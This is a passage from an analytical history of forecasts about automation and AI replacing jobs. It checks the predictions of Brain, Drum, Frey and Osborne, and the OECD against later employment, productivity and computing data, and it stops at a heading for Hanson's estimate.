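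Brain's figures imply an earlier date. A thousandfold gain in 20 years means one doubling about every two years. Going from 10 trillion to 1 quadrillion takes 6.6 doublings, or about 13 years, so a home computer would match the human brain in 2033 and equal ten brains by 2040. Brain never settled on one year, and in the same essay he also gives "the 2050 time frame" for a $1,000 computer with the speed and memory of a human brain, yet he expects robots to start filling jobs around 2030.

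Brain thought robots needed vision as well as computing speed, and in 2003 nobody had good enough vision algorithms. He correctly predicted significant progress within 20 years, which came from deep learning. But he also thought that good vision would suddenly make it easy for robots to handle objects in any human environment, and in 2026 they can still recognise a towel much more reliably than they can fold it.

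He expected employers to buy robots because they would be cheap. In 2030, a $10,000 humanoid would replace three cleaners who each worked six hours a day, and would pay for itself in four months. His arithmetic is correct. At the minimum wage of the time, $5.15 an hour, 18 hours of work cost about $93 a day, so the saved wages would cover the robot's price in 108 days. He also predicted that robots would run most restaurants by 2040 and that more than half of American workers would be unemployed by 2055.

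Brain supported that last figure with a list of 50 million jobs: 16 million in manufacturing, 15 million in wholesale and retail, 10 million in hotels and restaurants, 6 million in construction and 3 million in transport. The census he used counted 114 million employees, so the list covers 44 per cent of jobs rather than half. Losing those jobs would also lead to that much unemployment only if the people who lost them found no others.

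### Brain's predictions up to 2025

Several of Brain's dates have passed. Some come from Brain, in *Robots-in-2015*, and the one about unstoppable unemployment from Brain, in *Robotic Nation FAQ*.

| Prediction | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment grows and nobody can stop it | About 2013 | Wrong: it fell from 7.4% in 2013 to 3.7% in 2019 |
| Airlines begin to eliminate pilots | "As early as 2015" | Had not happened by December 2026 |
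| Self-service machines eliminate five million retail jobs | 2016 | Wrong: retail employment rose |
| Big retailers lay off ten million people | About 2020 | Wrong |
| A $500 games machine performs 10 trillion operations a second | 2020 | Right |
| The same machine has a terabyte of memory and a petabyte of storage | 2020 | Wrong |
| Robots that see, hear, move and handle objects about as well as people reach the market | 2025 | Humanoids were on sale, but without those abilities |

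Brain's hardware forecast was very accurate for processing speed but far too high for memory and storage. In November 2020 Sony launched the PlayStation 5 at $499, with a graphics chip that performs 10.3 trillion operations a second. It had 16 gigabytes of memory, about a sixtieth of what Brain expected, and less than a thousandth of the storage. Progress since then has been slower than the thousandfold gain in 20 years that he assumed. That rate requires a fourfold gain in four years, but the PlayStation 5 Pro of 2024 was about 1.6 times as fast as the original and cost $200 more.

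American retailers employed about 15.2 million people in 2001 and 15.8 million in 2016, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Self-service machines could have eliminated five million retail jobs only if shops had created more than five million others. Self-service checkouts in particular had less effect than Brain expected. In *The Rise of the Robots*, Skidelsky doubts that they count as automation, because the supermarket has merely passed some of the work to the customer.

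The forecast about pilots shows how much adoption can depend on regulation. Brain reasoned that autopilots already did much of the flying, that pilots were expensive, and that once one airline dropped them, its rivals would have to follow within a few years. But American rules require at least two pilots on an airliner, so no airline could be the first to drop them. Brain expected the 66,000 members of one pilots' union to lose their jobs, but the union now has about 80,000 members.

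### Filling Lake Michigan

Drum wanted to explain why decades of progress in computing had produced so little intelligence, and why that might change quickly. *Kevin Drum’s Article about AI and Technology*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes his illustration at length. Lake Michigan is empty in 1940. Someone adds one fluid ounce of water, then doubles the amount added every 18 months. By 1970 the lake holds as much water as a suburban swimming pool. In 2010 there are a few inches in places, in 2020 there are about 40 feet, and by 2025 the lake is full.

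The arithmetic is right. The US Environmental Protection Agency's page *Physical Features of the Great Lakes* gives the lake's volume as 4,920 cubic kilometres, or about 166 quadrillion fluid ounces. After n additions the lake holds 2ⁿ − 1 ounces, so it takes 58 additions to fill. The last comes 57 × 1.5 = 85.5 years after the first, in mid-2025.

The lake is too big for the comparison, however. According to ConservativeHome, Drum chose it because its volume in fluid ounces supposedly equals the number of calculations a brain performs each second. He put that number at 10 quadrillion, but the lake holds 17 times as many ounces. A lake of the right size would have been full in 2019. The table shows the effects of other changes.

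| Assumption | Year the lake is full |
|---|---|
| Drum's version | 2025 |
| A lake of 10 quadrillion ounces | 2019 |
| Lake Superior, about 2.5 times as large | 2027 |
| Lake Michigan, doubling every 22 months | 2044 |
| Lake Michigan, doubling every two years | 2054 |

Drum was therefore right that the exact size of the brain hardly matters, but the result depends heavily on the assumed doubling time of 18 months. The illustration assumes that a computer performed one calculation a second in 1940 and that speed then doubled every 18 months for 85 years. The starting point is fair, since Konrad Zuse's Z3 of 1941 took just under a second to add two numbers. Nvidia's RTX 5090 graphics card of 2025 performs 105 trillion calculations a second. Reaching that speed from the Z3's took 47 doublings, at an average of nearly 22 months each.

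The story also leaves out the price of the computer. Drum told Wood (2013), in *Your Brain = Lake Michigan*, that an average computer would match the brain by 2025. Japan's K supercomputer had already passed 10 quadrillion calculations a second in 2011. In 2025, even the RTX 5090 graphics card reached only about one per cent of that speed on ordinary decimal numbers, and about a third on the lowest-precision arithmetic used in AI.

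Drum expected computers as intelligent as people by 2040, which allowed 15 years to develop the software once the hardware was ready in 2025. AI Impacts' *List of Analyses of Time to Human-Level AI* records his forecast as 2040. Marketplace's *Why we could all be replaced by robots in the near future* (2013), the web summary of a radio interview with Drum, left out those 15 years and gave 2025 as the date by which robots would be taking all of its audience's jobs.

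### Different brains and different doubling times

Moravec, Brain and Drum disagreed widely about how much computing a brain does. The table converts the differences between their estimates into time, assuming that computing power doubles every 18 months.

| Estimate | Operations a second | Delay compared with Moravec's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, from the retina | 0.1 quadrillion | |
| Brain, 2003 | 1 quadrillion | 5 years |
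| Drum, 2013, and his lower figure in 2017 | 10 quadrillion | 10 years |
| Drum, upper figure in 2017 | 50 quadrillion | 13 years |

The choice of estimate for the brain's computing power can alone move the date by 10 to 13 years, but it does not explain the dates these writers gave. Drum's 2013 forecast required a computer a hundred times as powerful as Moravec's did, yet Drum expected it about five years sooner because he assumed faster growth in computing power.

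By 2017 Drum had become more cautious. In Mother Jones (2017) he predicted visible progress towards AI around 2025, a computer with a tenth of a brain's power in 2035, and full human-level AI in 2045. A tenfold gain in ten years means computing power doubles every three years. But he also wrote that it doubles every couple of years, and he expected the price of a brain's worth of computing to fall from more than $100 million to less than $1 million within ten years, which requires a doubling every 18 months. These rates lead to very different dates, and he did not choose between them.

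The price forecast came true early, if low-precision arithmetic counts. In 2022 Nvidia announced the DGX H100, a server that sold for well under $1 million and that the company rated at 32 quadrillion operations a second for AI. Drum had argued that specialised chips would keep progress going even if Moore's law failed, which was a better answer to worries about its end than anything in the lake story. Visible progress in AI also came slightly before 2025, though it relied on data centres full of specialised chips.

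### Drivers, translators and shop workers

Drum's most specific claim in 2017 was about lorries, and it was wrong. In October 2016 a lorry from Otto, a company owned by Uber, had carried 2,000 cases of beer 120 miles across Colorado with nobody at the wheel. Drum wrote that the technology would reach full production "within a few years" and put millions of truck drivers out of work. Uber closed its lorry programme in 2018, and another company, Aurora, began regular driverless deliveries in Texas in 2025. The number of Americans driving heavy lorries grew from about 1.75 million in 2017 to more than two million in 2023.

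Driverless taxis have done much better. Waymo has carried passengers without a driver in San Francisco since 2022 and now operates in 15 American cities, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo expands to Torrance, Manhattan Beach and other corners of L.A. County* (2026). Its paid rides rose from about 50,000 a week in May 2024 to more than 500,000 in 2026, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*. Bloomberg's city figures, cited in Herger's *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (2026), add up to at least 3,600 cars. About 80 per cent of the crashes reported in Los Angeles County this year caused no apparent injury, and fewer than 1 per cent caused a suspected serious one. Waymo reports that its crashes per million miles have fallen every year since 2023.

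Those rides still replace few drivers. If each human driver completed two rides an hour and worked 40 hours a week, about 6,250 drivers could provide half a million rides in a week. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, also found that Waymo's cars now drive nearly half of their miles without a passenger.

In November 2026 California banned Waymo from its freeways after three of the company's cars entered a construction zone and another tried to get round police vehicles that were slowing the traffic. Сега's *Waymo спря безпилотните таксита след инциденти* (2026) reports that Waymo then suspended freeway rides everywhere. Lorries do most of their work on such roads, so the ban concerns the kind of driving that matters most to Drum's forecast.

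Drum took his other dates from a survey of AI researchers, who thought that machines could fully automate the work of translators, commercial drivers and retail salespeople during the 2020s. The forecast period has three years left, and the word "could" makes the forecast hard to disprove. So far the results differ by occupation.

Translation has come closest, because machines now translate ordinary text well in seconds. American employers had just over 50,000 interpreters and translators in 2023, about as many as in 2017, but that count omits freelancers, who do much of the work. In a survey by Britain's Society of Authors in January 2024, 36 per cent of translators said they had already lost work to generative AI. The number of American retail salespeople fell from about 4.4 million in 2017 to 3.7 million in 2023. Online shopping probably explains more of the fall than AI, since shops and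 warehouses hired more people to stock shelves and pack orders.

Drum also quoted the investor Kai-Fu Lee, who expected AI to replace half of human jobs within ten years. With one year left, AI has not replaced jobs on that scale.

### Robots or robber barons

The economists' debate began with *Race Against the Machine*, a 2011 book by Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). They argued that digital technology was already displacing workers faster than the economy could adjust. They borrowed an image from the inventor Ray Kurzweil, in which someone puts one grain of rice on the first square of a chessboard, two on the second, and keeps doubling, so the quantities become enormous only in the second half of the board. Counting one doubling every 18 months from 1958, they calculated that computing had reached the second half in 2006. Haupt's *Automation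 and the Non-workforce* quotes their 2014 book, which describes progress in robots and computers as gradual for a long time and then sudden. The chessboard image explains how growth can surprise people, but it doesn't show when anything will happen, because the thirty-third doubling is no different from the thirty-second.

The economist Paul Krugman moved the argument from jobs to income in December 2012. *Blogs review* (2012), from the Brussels think tank Bruegel, describes how a discussion about American factories turned into one about "capital-biased technological change", meaning technology that increases capital owners' share of income. For example, an economy might produce 100 and pay 65 of it to workers. If new machines raise output to 120 but cut the workers' share to 55 per cent, workers receive 66, almost the same as before, while the owners' income rises from 35 to 54. *The Robots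 Are Coming*, a discussion on the website MetaFilter, quotes Krugman's conclusion that better education would do little about this kind of inequality, because the rewards go to people with assets.

The labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers, had fallen since about 2000. Techdirt's *Robots Or Robber Barons?* discusses Krugman's two explanations, that machines might be replacing people or that large firms might be using monopoly power to raise prices and hold down wages. The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank close to the unions, later said the cause was policy on trade, collective bargaining and unemployment rather than technology.

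Drum thought robots were part of the cause of five trends since about 2000: a smaller share of people in work, fewer job openings, flat middle-class incomes, companies hoarding cash and a falling labour share. He admitted in *Who Will Own Our Future Robot Overlords?*, in Mother Jones, that he had not come close to proving it. But he proposed a test, which Birch (2013) reproduces in *When robots do the work*. If the trends recovered with the economy, there was less to worry about, but if they kept getting worse, a new era had begun.

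Most of Drum's indicators recovered. The share of Americans aged 25 to 54 with a job rose from 76 per cent in 2013 to above 80 per cent by 2020, and was about as high in 2025. Job openings rose from about 4 million in 2013 to more than 7 million in 2025, and median household income grew strongly in the late 2010s. The labour share did not recover. The Bureau of Labor Statistics put it at 53.8 per cent in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since records began in 1947. These results count against the idea that machines were already making people unemployable, but they do not settle Krugman's question about income.

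### Why so many jobs remained

Martin Ford, a software entrepreneur, made the most pessimistic case in his 2015 book *Rise of the Robots*. He thought that even machines with narrow abilities would leave most adults unable to find work. One of his reasons was that falling computer prices could displace many jobs at once if automating them took about the same amount of computing power.

Hanson (2015) argued in *How To Survive a Robot Uprising* that computer prices had fallen dramatically for 70 years while machines had displaced jobs at a fairly steady rate. The computing power needed to automate a job must therefore vary greatly from job to job, and there was no particular reason to expect many jobs to be automated at once in the near future. The same argument applies to Drum's lake analogy, which treats every job as needing the same computing power. Brookings' 2013 article *For the Last Time,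 Robots Do NOT Cause Unemployment* replied to Drum similarly, noting that the fastest computers had become a billion times faster between 1964 and 2007, yet unemployment was still no higher than 5 per cent.

Drum could answer that a lake bed looks dry until the last few doublings. That is logically sound, but it means no evidence from before 2025 could count against him. Hanson's argument is also somewhat weaker now, because a single language model can do part of the work in hundreds of office occupations. A cluster of jobs may therefore exist after all, though it would depend more on a common method than on the price of hardware.

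Hanson also bet $1,200, at odds of 12 to 1, that the labour share would not fall below 40 per cent by 2025, and he won easily. AI researchers had told him informally that their fields had covered 5 to 10 per cent of the distance to human ability in 20 years, and he extrapolated that the rest would take two to four centuries. Eleven years later, AI systems write most kinds of software, so his estimate was far too long for work done on a computer.

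The MIT economist David Autor gave the fullest reply to the pessimists in *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?* (2015). He argued that machines replace people in some tasks but make them more valuable in others. One of his examples was the cash machine, which Brain had listed among the first signs of mass unemployment. The number of cash machines in the United States rose from about 100,000 in 1995 to 400,000 in 2010, but the number of bank tellers also rose, from about 500,000 in 1980 to 550,000 in 2010. Each branch needed fewer tellers, so banks could afford to open more branches, and tellers spent more time selling services. Teller numbers later fell as customers moved to banking on their phones and banks closed branches, and by 2023 there were only about 350,000 tellers.

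Autor also relied on the philosopher Michael Polanyi's observation that people know more than they can explain. Programmers could not write rules for recognising a face or judging an argument, so people kept those tasks. Neural networks largely avoid this problem by learning from examples. In 2026 the objection is weak for language and images but stronger for physical work, where examples are scarce. Autor never treated the past as a guarantee, and wrote that no economic law ensures that every adult can earn a living.

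### Software as well as hardware

Luke Muehlhauser, who later wrote the history of early AI forecasts, ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. He complained in Quartz that Drum had spent at least ten paragraphs on Moore's law and one sentence on the difficulty of the software. He gave fuller reasons in an essay for MIRI.

Software can improve faster than hardware, but unpredictably. One production-planning problem would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 and about a minute in 2003. Faster processors sped up the solution about 1,000 times, and better algorithms about 43,000 times. Other problems saw little improvement. Muehlhauser compared AI to mathematics, where experts cannot predict which problem will be solved first. In the 1920s David Hilbert reportedly said that everyone in his audience would live to see a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, that some would see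 Fermat's last theorem proved, and that none would see a proof that 2 to the power √2 was transcendental (not a solution of any polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients). Mathematicians proved the third within a few years and Fermat's last theorem in 1994, but the Riemann hypothesis was still unproved when Muehlhauser wrote in 2013.

Muehlhauser saw some value in trend extrapolation. At the 1989 World Computer Chess Championship, David Levy asked 43 participants when a program would beat the human world champion. Only one chose the right year, 1997. Thirteen expected it between 1992 and 1995, 28 expected it after 1997, including 11 who said 2010 or later, and one said never. Kurzweil extended the steady rise in the strength of chess programs and was almost exactly right. His trend measured chess skill itself, so the forecast needed hardly any assumption linking the trend to the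 outcome. Muehlhauser wanted a similar measure for AI in general that was predictable and would clearly show when AI had arrived, but he knew of none.

He concluded that nobody should be more than 70 per cent confident that AI would arrive within 30 years, or more than 70 per cent confident that it would take over 100. This was a reasonable judgement of the evidence in 2013, and more careful than Drum's "very likely" within a couple of decades. Advances since then favour Drum's date over a wait of a century. The objection that AI also needs software still applies to forecasts based on hardware alone, but it no longer gives much reason to expect long delays in automating office work, because much of that software now exists.

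### The missing productivity growth

If machines were replacing workers on a large scale, the remaining workers would produce much more per hour, but American output per hour grew by only about 1.5 per cent a year between 2005 and 2019, roughly half the rate of the preceding decade. Matthew Yglesias made this objection in *The automation myth*. He pointed out that from 1950 to 1973, when automation was advancing quickly, wages rose about 2.2 per cent a year faster than inflation, employment grew and people worked shorter hours. James Surowiecki argued in Wired in 2017 that a robot revolution would bring rapid productivity growth and scarce jobs, and that the United States had neither.

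Drum called the argument from slow productivity growth one of the two worst against him. He replied in Mother Jones' *Robots* that productivity figures could not yet reflect AI because AI did not exist, and he expected the first signs of it in about ten years. The reply is a correct defence of his forecast for the 2030s and 2040s, but it does not help his claim that automation had been reducing employment and wages since 2000, because ordinary automation would also have raised productivity. Slow productivity growth is easier to explain if the labour share fell because of monopoly power, which does not require technology to improve.

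The objection gives a way to check Drum's later dates. He expected routine work, done by nearly half of the American labour force, to disappear by the mid-2030s. For half as many people to produce the same output by 2035, output per worker would have to grow by about 8 per cent a year from 2026. American productivity growth rose to between 2 and 3 per cent in 2024, a good rate but one the country had also reached in the 1990s. Since capable AI now exists, people who claim that machines have already displaced workers on a large scale can no longer use Drum's reply.

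### Stipends, taxes and official indifference

Brain wanted the government to pay every citizen $25,000 a year. That would have cost more than $7 trillion for about 290 million people, in an economy that by his figure produced $10 trillion. He proposed to start with $500 each in 2004 and $1,000 in 2005, and expected the extra spending to make the economy grow until it could afford the full payments. In 2013 Drum preferred high taxes on capital, and in 2017 he compared a larger welfare state, two levels of basic income, public ownership of robots and a tax on robots. He thought a robot tax would mostly drive the machines abroad, though it might slow job losses a little. The European Parliament had considered and rejected such a tax that year.

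Skidelsky, a historian of economics, suggested cutting the working week from 40 hours to 30, then 20, then 10. An advantage of his proposal is that it does not depend on a forecast of when machines will match human labour, since a country can shorten hours as fast as productivity allows. He acknowledged that employers would still have to share the gains with their staff.

Officials in Washington paid little attention to these dates. Drum complained that the Obama administration's 48-page report on preparing for AI gave less than a page to the economy, although the White House published a separate report on that subject in December 2016. Steven Mnuchin, President Trump's Treasury Secretary, said in 2017 that AI would not threaten jobs for another 50 or 100 years and was "not even on my radar screen". Lawrence Summers, a former Treasury Secretary, replied that AI was already changing retailing,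 banking and medicine, and by 2024 translators were reporting that they had lost work to it.

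## Frey and Osborne's estimate that 47 per cent of US jobs were at risk

In September 2013, a few months after Drum's first article, the economist Carl Benedikt Frey and the machine learning researcher Michael Osborne, both at the University of Oxford, estimated that 47 per cent of American jobs were at high risk of automation. They judged which existing occupations computers could take over, rather than extending a trend, and said very little about when this might happen. Journalists and officials still often treated the figure as a forecast of how many jobs would disappear by about 2030.

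### From 70 occupations to 702

In *The Future of Employment* (2013), Frey and Osborne argued that computers could already do almost any task given enough data about it. They made three exceptions, which they called engineering bottlenecks. Robots had trouble recognising and handling irregular objects in cluttered places. Programs could produce new ideas, but nobody could specify which ones people would value. Computers were also poor at social tasks such as negotiating, persuading and caring for people.

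The study took its descriptions of occupations from O*NET, a database developed for the US Department of Labor. Frey and Osborne worked with a group of machine learning researchers to label 70 occupations, choosing only those they felt most confident about. They read each occupation's task list and asked whether "state of the art computer-controlled equipment" could do all of the tasks, given enough data. They labelled the occupation 1 if it could and 0 if it could not.

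They then chose nine O*NET ratings that matched the bottlenecks. Three concern physical work: finger dexterity, manual dexterity and how often people work in cramped spaces. Two concern creativity (originality and knowledge of fine arts), and four concern social skill (perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion and caring for others). A statistical model learned from the 70 labelled occupations how the ratings went with the labels. It then gave each of 702 occupations a score, f, and converted the score into a probability:

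P = 1 / (1 + e^(−f))

Frey and Osborne counted workers as being at high risk if their occupation had a probability of automation above 70 per cent. That came to 47 per cent of the 138 million workers covered, or about 65 million people. Another 19 per cent worked in occupations with a probability between 30 and 70 per cent, and 33 per cent in occupations below that. The high-risk group included most workers in transport, offices and factories, and many in sales and services. Low-paid occupations generally had higher probabilities than well-paid ones.

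To check the model, Frey and Osborne trained it on half of the labelled occupations, used it to predict the labels of the other half, and repeated this with 100 random splits. Given one occupation labelled automatable and one labelled not automatable, the model ranked them correctly about 89 per cent of the time. This is good evidence that they applied their labels consistently, but it doesn't show that the labels were right. Handel, an economist at the Bureau of Labor Statistics, makes this objection in *Occupational Projections, Automation, and the Future of Work*, noting that nobody compared the labels with actual automation and doubting that roofers, fashion models and personal care aides belong in the high-risk group.

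Wolters (2020), in *Robots, Automation, and Employment*, found other odd results. Airline pilots have an 18 per cent probability of automation and drivers of forklifts and similar vehicles 93 per cent, although autopilots already do most of the flying. Wolters also points out that the labels assume the necessary data exist. The researchers labelled taxi drivers automatable on the assumption that someone would gather enough data about roads, weather and driving. Driverless taxis now work in several American cities, which supports that label, but collecting the data took years and a great deal of money.

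### Why the estimate has no date

Frey and Osborne used labels for some occupations to predict labels for others, whereas Moravec and Drum projected a quantity forward in time. Their model has no growth rate or doubling time, and it describes jobs as they were in 2010. Its 70 per cent threshold is a level of confidence rather than something machines will reach in a particular year.

Frey and Osborne labelled occupations by asking whether existing equipment could do the work. They give a timescale only when interpreting the result, where they say that the high-risk jobs could be automated "over some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two". No calculation supports this timescale. In 1981, Ayres and Miller had similarly asked firms which jobs robots could do and then judged the timing separately.

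Frey and Osborne wrote that they made no attempt to estimate how many jobs machines would take, which would depend on wages, the price of machines, regulation and public acceptance. But they also suggested reading the probabilities as "a rough timeline", with computers replacing people in the highest-scoring occupations first. This does not follow. The model gives bookkeeping clerks a probability of 98 per cent because their ratings closely resemble those of occupations the researchers had labelled automatable. Even if it is almost certain that a machine will eventually do the clerks' job, the probability does not show when.

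Economists now call such figures exposure measures, and usually express them as a share of an occupation's tasks. To get a date from one, a forecaster must add assumptions about capability, cost and adoption. The consultancy McKinsey attempted this in 2017. According to Wolters, it assumed that hardware costs would fall by 16 per cent a year and software costs by 5.3 per cent, and that a product would take between 5 and 16 years to reach half of its market once it made economic sense. McKinsey concluded that automation would displace between 10 million and 800 million jobs worldwide by 2030, though one magazine headline gave only the upper figure. That figure is 80 times the lower one, so the estimate depends heavily on the added assumptions.

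### How the figure became a forecast

In 2015 Frey and Osborne worked with the BBC on a web tool called "Will a robot take your job?", which let visitors type in an occupation and see the likelihood that it could be automated within two decades. The tool left out the words "perhaps" and "unspecified", which the study had used to qualify its timescale. The Research Excellence Framework, Britain's official assessment of university research, cites the tool as an example of the study's influence.

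Experts dropped the qualifications too. Rodney Brooks, whom Handel quotes, complained in 2017 that the study seemed to predict a fall from 1 million grounds and maintenance workers to 50,000 in 10 to 20 years, when no robots were doing that work. Brooks was right that no robots were doing it, but he treated a probability of 95 per cent as the loss of 95 per cent of the jobs. *Robot-proof* (2019), an article from Frey and Osborne's own institution, the Oxford Martin School, called the result a "startling prediction".

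Researchers elsewhere applied the American scores to their own countries' workforces, which assumes that an occupation involves the same tasks everywhere. They estimated that 59 per cent of jobs in Germany and about 35 per cent in Finland were at high risk. The International Labour Organization put the share at 56 per cent across five countries in South-East Asia, and said technology could displace these jobs "over the next decade or two".

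The Bank of England's chief economist, Andrew Haldane, presented a British version in a speech in November 2015. About a third of British jobs had a probability of automation above 66 per cent, which Haldane counted as high. He also multiplied the number of people in each occupation by its probability and added up the results, which gave 15 million jobs, or nearly half of all employment. Newspapers mostly reported the 15 million. Both figures use the same probabilities and differ only in how they count jobs. The second is the number of jobs one would expect to be automatable if the probabilities were correct, but neither figure is tied to a date.

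The World Bank's *World Development Report* of 2016 found that two thirds of jobs in developing countries were technically open to automation, but expected low wages and slow adoption to reduce the effect. A machine that replaces an American clerk at a profit may lose money in a country where clerks earn a tenth as much. Frey and Osborne had not included wages or the speed of adoption in their estimate.

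President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers used the scores in its annual report of February 2016. It grouped occupations by pay and gave a typical probability of automation of 83 per cent for jobs paying less than $20 an hour, 31 per cent for those paying $20 to $40, and 4 per cent for those paying more. A White House report on AI and the economy repeated the numbers that December, but described them as the share of jobs in each group that would come under pressure. These are different quantities, because if every low-paid job had a probability of 83 per cent, all of them would count as high risk.

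### The OECD's answer of 9 per cent

The December report also gave a range of 9 to 47 per cent for the share of jobs under threat over the next decade or so. The lower figure came from *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* (2016), a paper for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, whose members are mostly rich countries. Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn, who wrote it, objected that machines take over tasks rather than whole occupations, and that people with the same job title often do different things.

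Frey and Osborne gave bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks, for example, a 98 per cent probability of automation, so every clerk counted as being at high risk. But Arntz and colleagues found in a survey of American workers that only 24 per cent of these clerks did their job without either group work or face-to-face contact, tasks that were then hard to automate. Among retail salespeople, to whom Frey and Osborne gave a probability of 92 per cent, only 4 per cent worked without either.

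To estimate the risk for individual workers, the researchers used an international survey that asked adults what they did at work. The survey recorded only broad groups of occupations, so each American respondent matched several of Frey and Osborne's scores. The researchers first gave these scores equal weight and fitted a model that predicted the score from the person's tasks, education, pay and other details. They then gave more weight to the scores closest to the prediction and refitted the model, repeating both steps until the weights stopped changing. Only 9 per cent of American workers had a final predicted score of at least 70 per cent. The average for 21 countries was also 9 per cent, ranging from 6 per cent in South Korea and Estonia to 12 per cent in Germany and Austria.

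The gap between 47 and 9 per cent makes the disagreement look larger than it is. Suppose ten bookkeepers all have a score of 98 per cent. A task-based model then gives 80 per cent to the two who work alone and 60 per cent to the eight who meet clients. The number at high risk falls from ten to two, although the average score is still 64 per cent. In the OECD paper, scores that had clustered near the two extremes similarly moved towards the middle.

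Frey told the New Statesman that the OECD had not shown that differences within occupations explained the gap, and called the 47 per cent figure "the most methodologically solid prediction out there". The first point is reasonable. In March 2017 the accountancy firm PwC applied a different statistical model to the same international survey and estimated that 38 per cent of American jobs were at high risk by the early 2030s, compared with 30 per cent in Britain. If the survey's information about tasks were enough to bring the figure down to 9 per cent, PwC should have found something similar, so the choice of model evidently matters a lot. A later OECD estimate, which Broecke cites, put 14 per cent of jobs at high risk and about another third at risk of significant change.

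PwC's date is a judgement about how quickly the technology will develop and spread. It does not come from the survey, which recorded what people did at work in about 2012. The date also applies to jobs at risk, not jobs lost, so the number of Americans in work in 2033 cannot by itself show whether PwC was right.

All these estimates share two weaknesses. They rely, directly or indirectly, on the original 70 labels. They also measure whether a machine could do most or all of a job, but a firm can cut staff without fully automating any job. If software does the data entry for ten bookkeepers, four of them may be able to handle all the clients.

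### Employment in the occupations at risk

In 2022, the Bureau of Labor Statistics examined 27 occupations that well-known books and papers on automation had used as examples. Employment in these occupations grew by 7.5 per cent from 2008 to 2018, compared with 6.6 per cent for all jobs. The table shows the growth of some of them beside Frey and Osborne's probabilities.

| Occupation | Frey and Osborne's probability | Change in jobs, 2008–2018 |
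|---|---|---|
| Telemarketers | 99% | −51% |
| Cashiers | 97% | +3% |
| Paralegals and legal assistants | 94% | +14% |
| Retail salespeople | 92% | +0.5% |
| Drivers of heavy lorries | 79% | +9% |
| Customer service representatives | 55% | +32% |
| Computer programmers | 48% | −41% |
| Interpreters and translators | 38% | +49% |
| Reporters | 11% | −28% |

Telemarketing declined, as its score suggested, but the Bureau attributes this mostly to caller ID and official do-not-call lists. It attributes most of the expected further decline in programming jobs to work moving abroad. Reporters lost jobs as the internet took readers and advertising from newspapers. The ten occupations that earlier computers had probably not affected grew by 13.9 per cent, while the 17 they had affected grew by only 2.7 per cent. Older technologies were therefore still displacing people at a time when attention was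 on newer ones.

The Bureau's article describes the 47 per cent as a forecast that the total number of jobs would fall by that much in 20 years. Frey and Osborne never made that forecast, but the article is a good test of the version that had spread through the press. A 47 per cent fall over 20 years requires a loss of about 27 per cent each decade. From 1999 to 2018, only 15 per cent of occupations, which held 9 per cent of jobs, shrank by at least 25 per cent a decade.

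It is a weaker test of the study itself, because the 27 occupations did not come from Frey and Osborne's list and the decade ended before language models were of much practical use. Growth also does not prove that machines were unable to do the work, since employers may have found people cheaper or needed more of the service. Handel reached a similar conclusion using Frey and Osborne's own risk groups, finding that high-risk jobs' share of total employment was likely to fall by only 2 to 4 percentage points between 2010 and 2030.

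A 2021 OECD study, *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation*, offers more support for measuring risk. Over about a decade in 21 countries, employment grew by 6 per cent in high-risk jobs and by 18 per cent in low-risk ones. Risk scores can therefore help identify which jobs will grow more slowly, even when the number of jobs at risk does not indicate how many will disappear.

In 2023, when the first of the two decades ended, American employers had about 156 million people on their payrolls, 20 million more than in 2013. The number of bookkeeping clerks, whose jobs Frey and Osborne gave a 98 per cent probability of automation, fell from about 1.8 million in 2012 to 1.7 million in 2022. The second decade ends in 2033. Whether AI has begun to reduce office employment since 2022 is a separate dispute.

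### Revisions after generative AI

By 2018 policymakers were asking how careful researchers could arrive at estimates as different as 47, 14 and 9 per cent. Osborne and Frey (2018), in *Automation and the future of work*, replied that they had shown how much work machines might take over and had not predicted an employment apocalypse. They compared their estimate with a hypothetical one from 1900 about farming, which then employed over 40 per cent of Americans and later shrank without causing mass unemployment. The comparison is fair, but farming's decline took most of a century, not a decade or two.

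Generative AI, which produces text, images and computer code, tested two of the three bottlenecks. In *Generative AI and the Future of Work* (2023), Frey and Osborne reconsidered their argument and largely kept it. Frey told Fortune (2023) that the technology was suited to "sequels rather than breakthroughs", because nobody can tell a program what to aim for when the goal is something entirely new. Frey and Osborne expected companies to use it mainly where mistakes do little harm, as in customer service. According to an article for the University of Oxford, many jobs will be automated, but not because of generative AI, and the 2013 bottlenecks will continue to hold unless there are major breakthroughs.

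Three years later, the physical bottleneck has held up best, since robots still can't reliably tidy an ordinary home. The creative bottleneck has held up less well. In 2013 Frey and Osborne gave mathematicians as an example of people protected by their originality, but AI systems have since proved theorems that had defeated mathematicians for decades. They also noted that no chat program had convinced judges that it was human, which language models can now do. They did foresee that programs would learn to write software from large collections of code, but their model gave developers of application software only about a 4 per cent probability of automation, because the job scored highly for originality.

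Newer exposure measures rank occupations very differently. Tyna Eloundou and colleagues asked people and the language model GPT-4 whether access to such a model could halve the time a task takes. About 80 per cent of American workers had at least some such tasks, and for 19 per cent these made up at least half of the job. For *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, Schaal (2025) had three AI models rate some 19,000 tasks on features such as how much data exists about them and how much they depend on knowledge that is hard to put into words. In the resulting index, management, engineering and science were the most exposed, and maintenance, farming and construction the least.

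The resulting index is negatively correlated with Frey and Osborne's scores, so occupations that looked risky in 2013 tend to look safer in 2025. Schaal also finds that measures made before language models generally have little in common with those made since. One of the three models rated almost every job with "technician" in its title as highly exposed, apparently because of the word, but the reversal is too broad for such errors to explain. It matters to anyone who uses exposure to plan ahead. In 2013 Frey and Osborne advised workers to acquire creative and social skills. Someone who followed that advice into management or science now works in a field that the newer index rates among the most exposed.

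## Surveys and collections of forecasts by AI researchers

Measures of exposure like Frey and Osborne's give no date, so people who wanted one often asked AI researchers. Most surveys asked directly for the year when machines would outperform people at everything. The economist Robin Hanson instead asked researchers how far their own fields had come, and from their answers calculated that it would take two to four centuries. The largest surveys gave estimates of a few decades for every task and about a century for every occupation.

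### Hanson's rate-of-progress estimate

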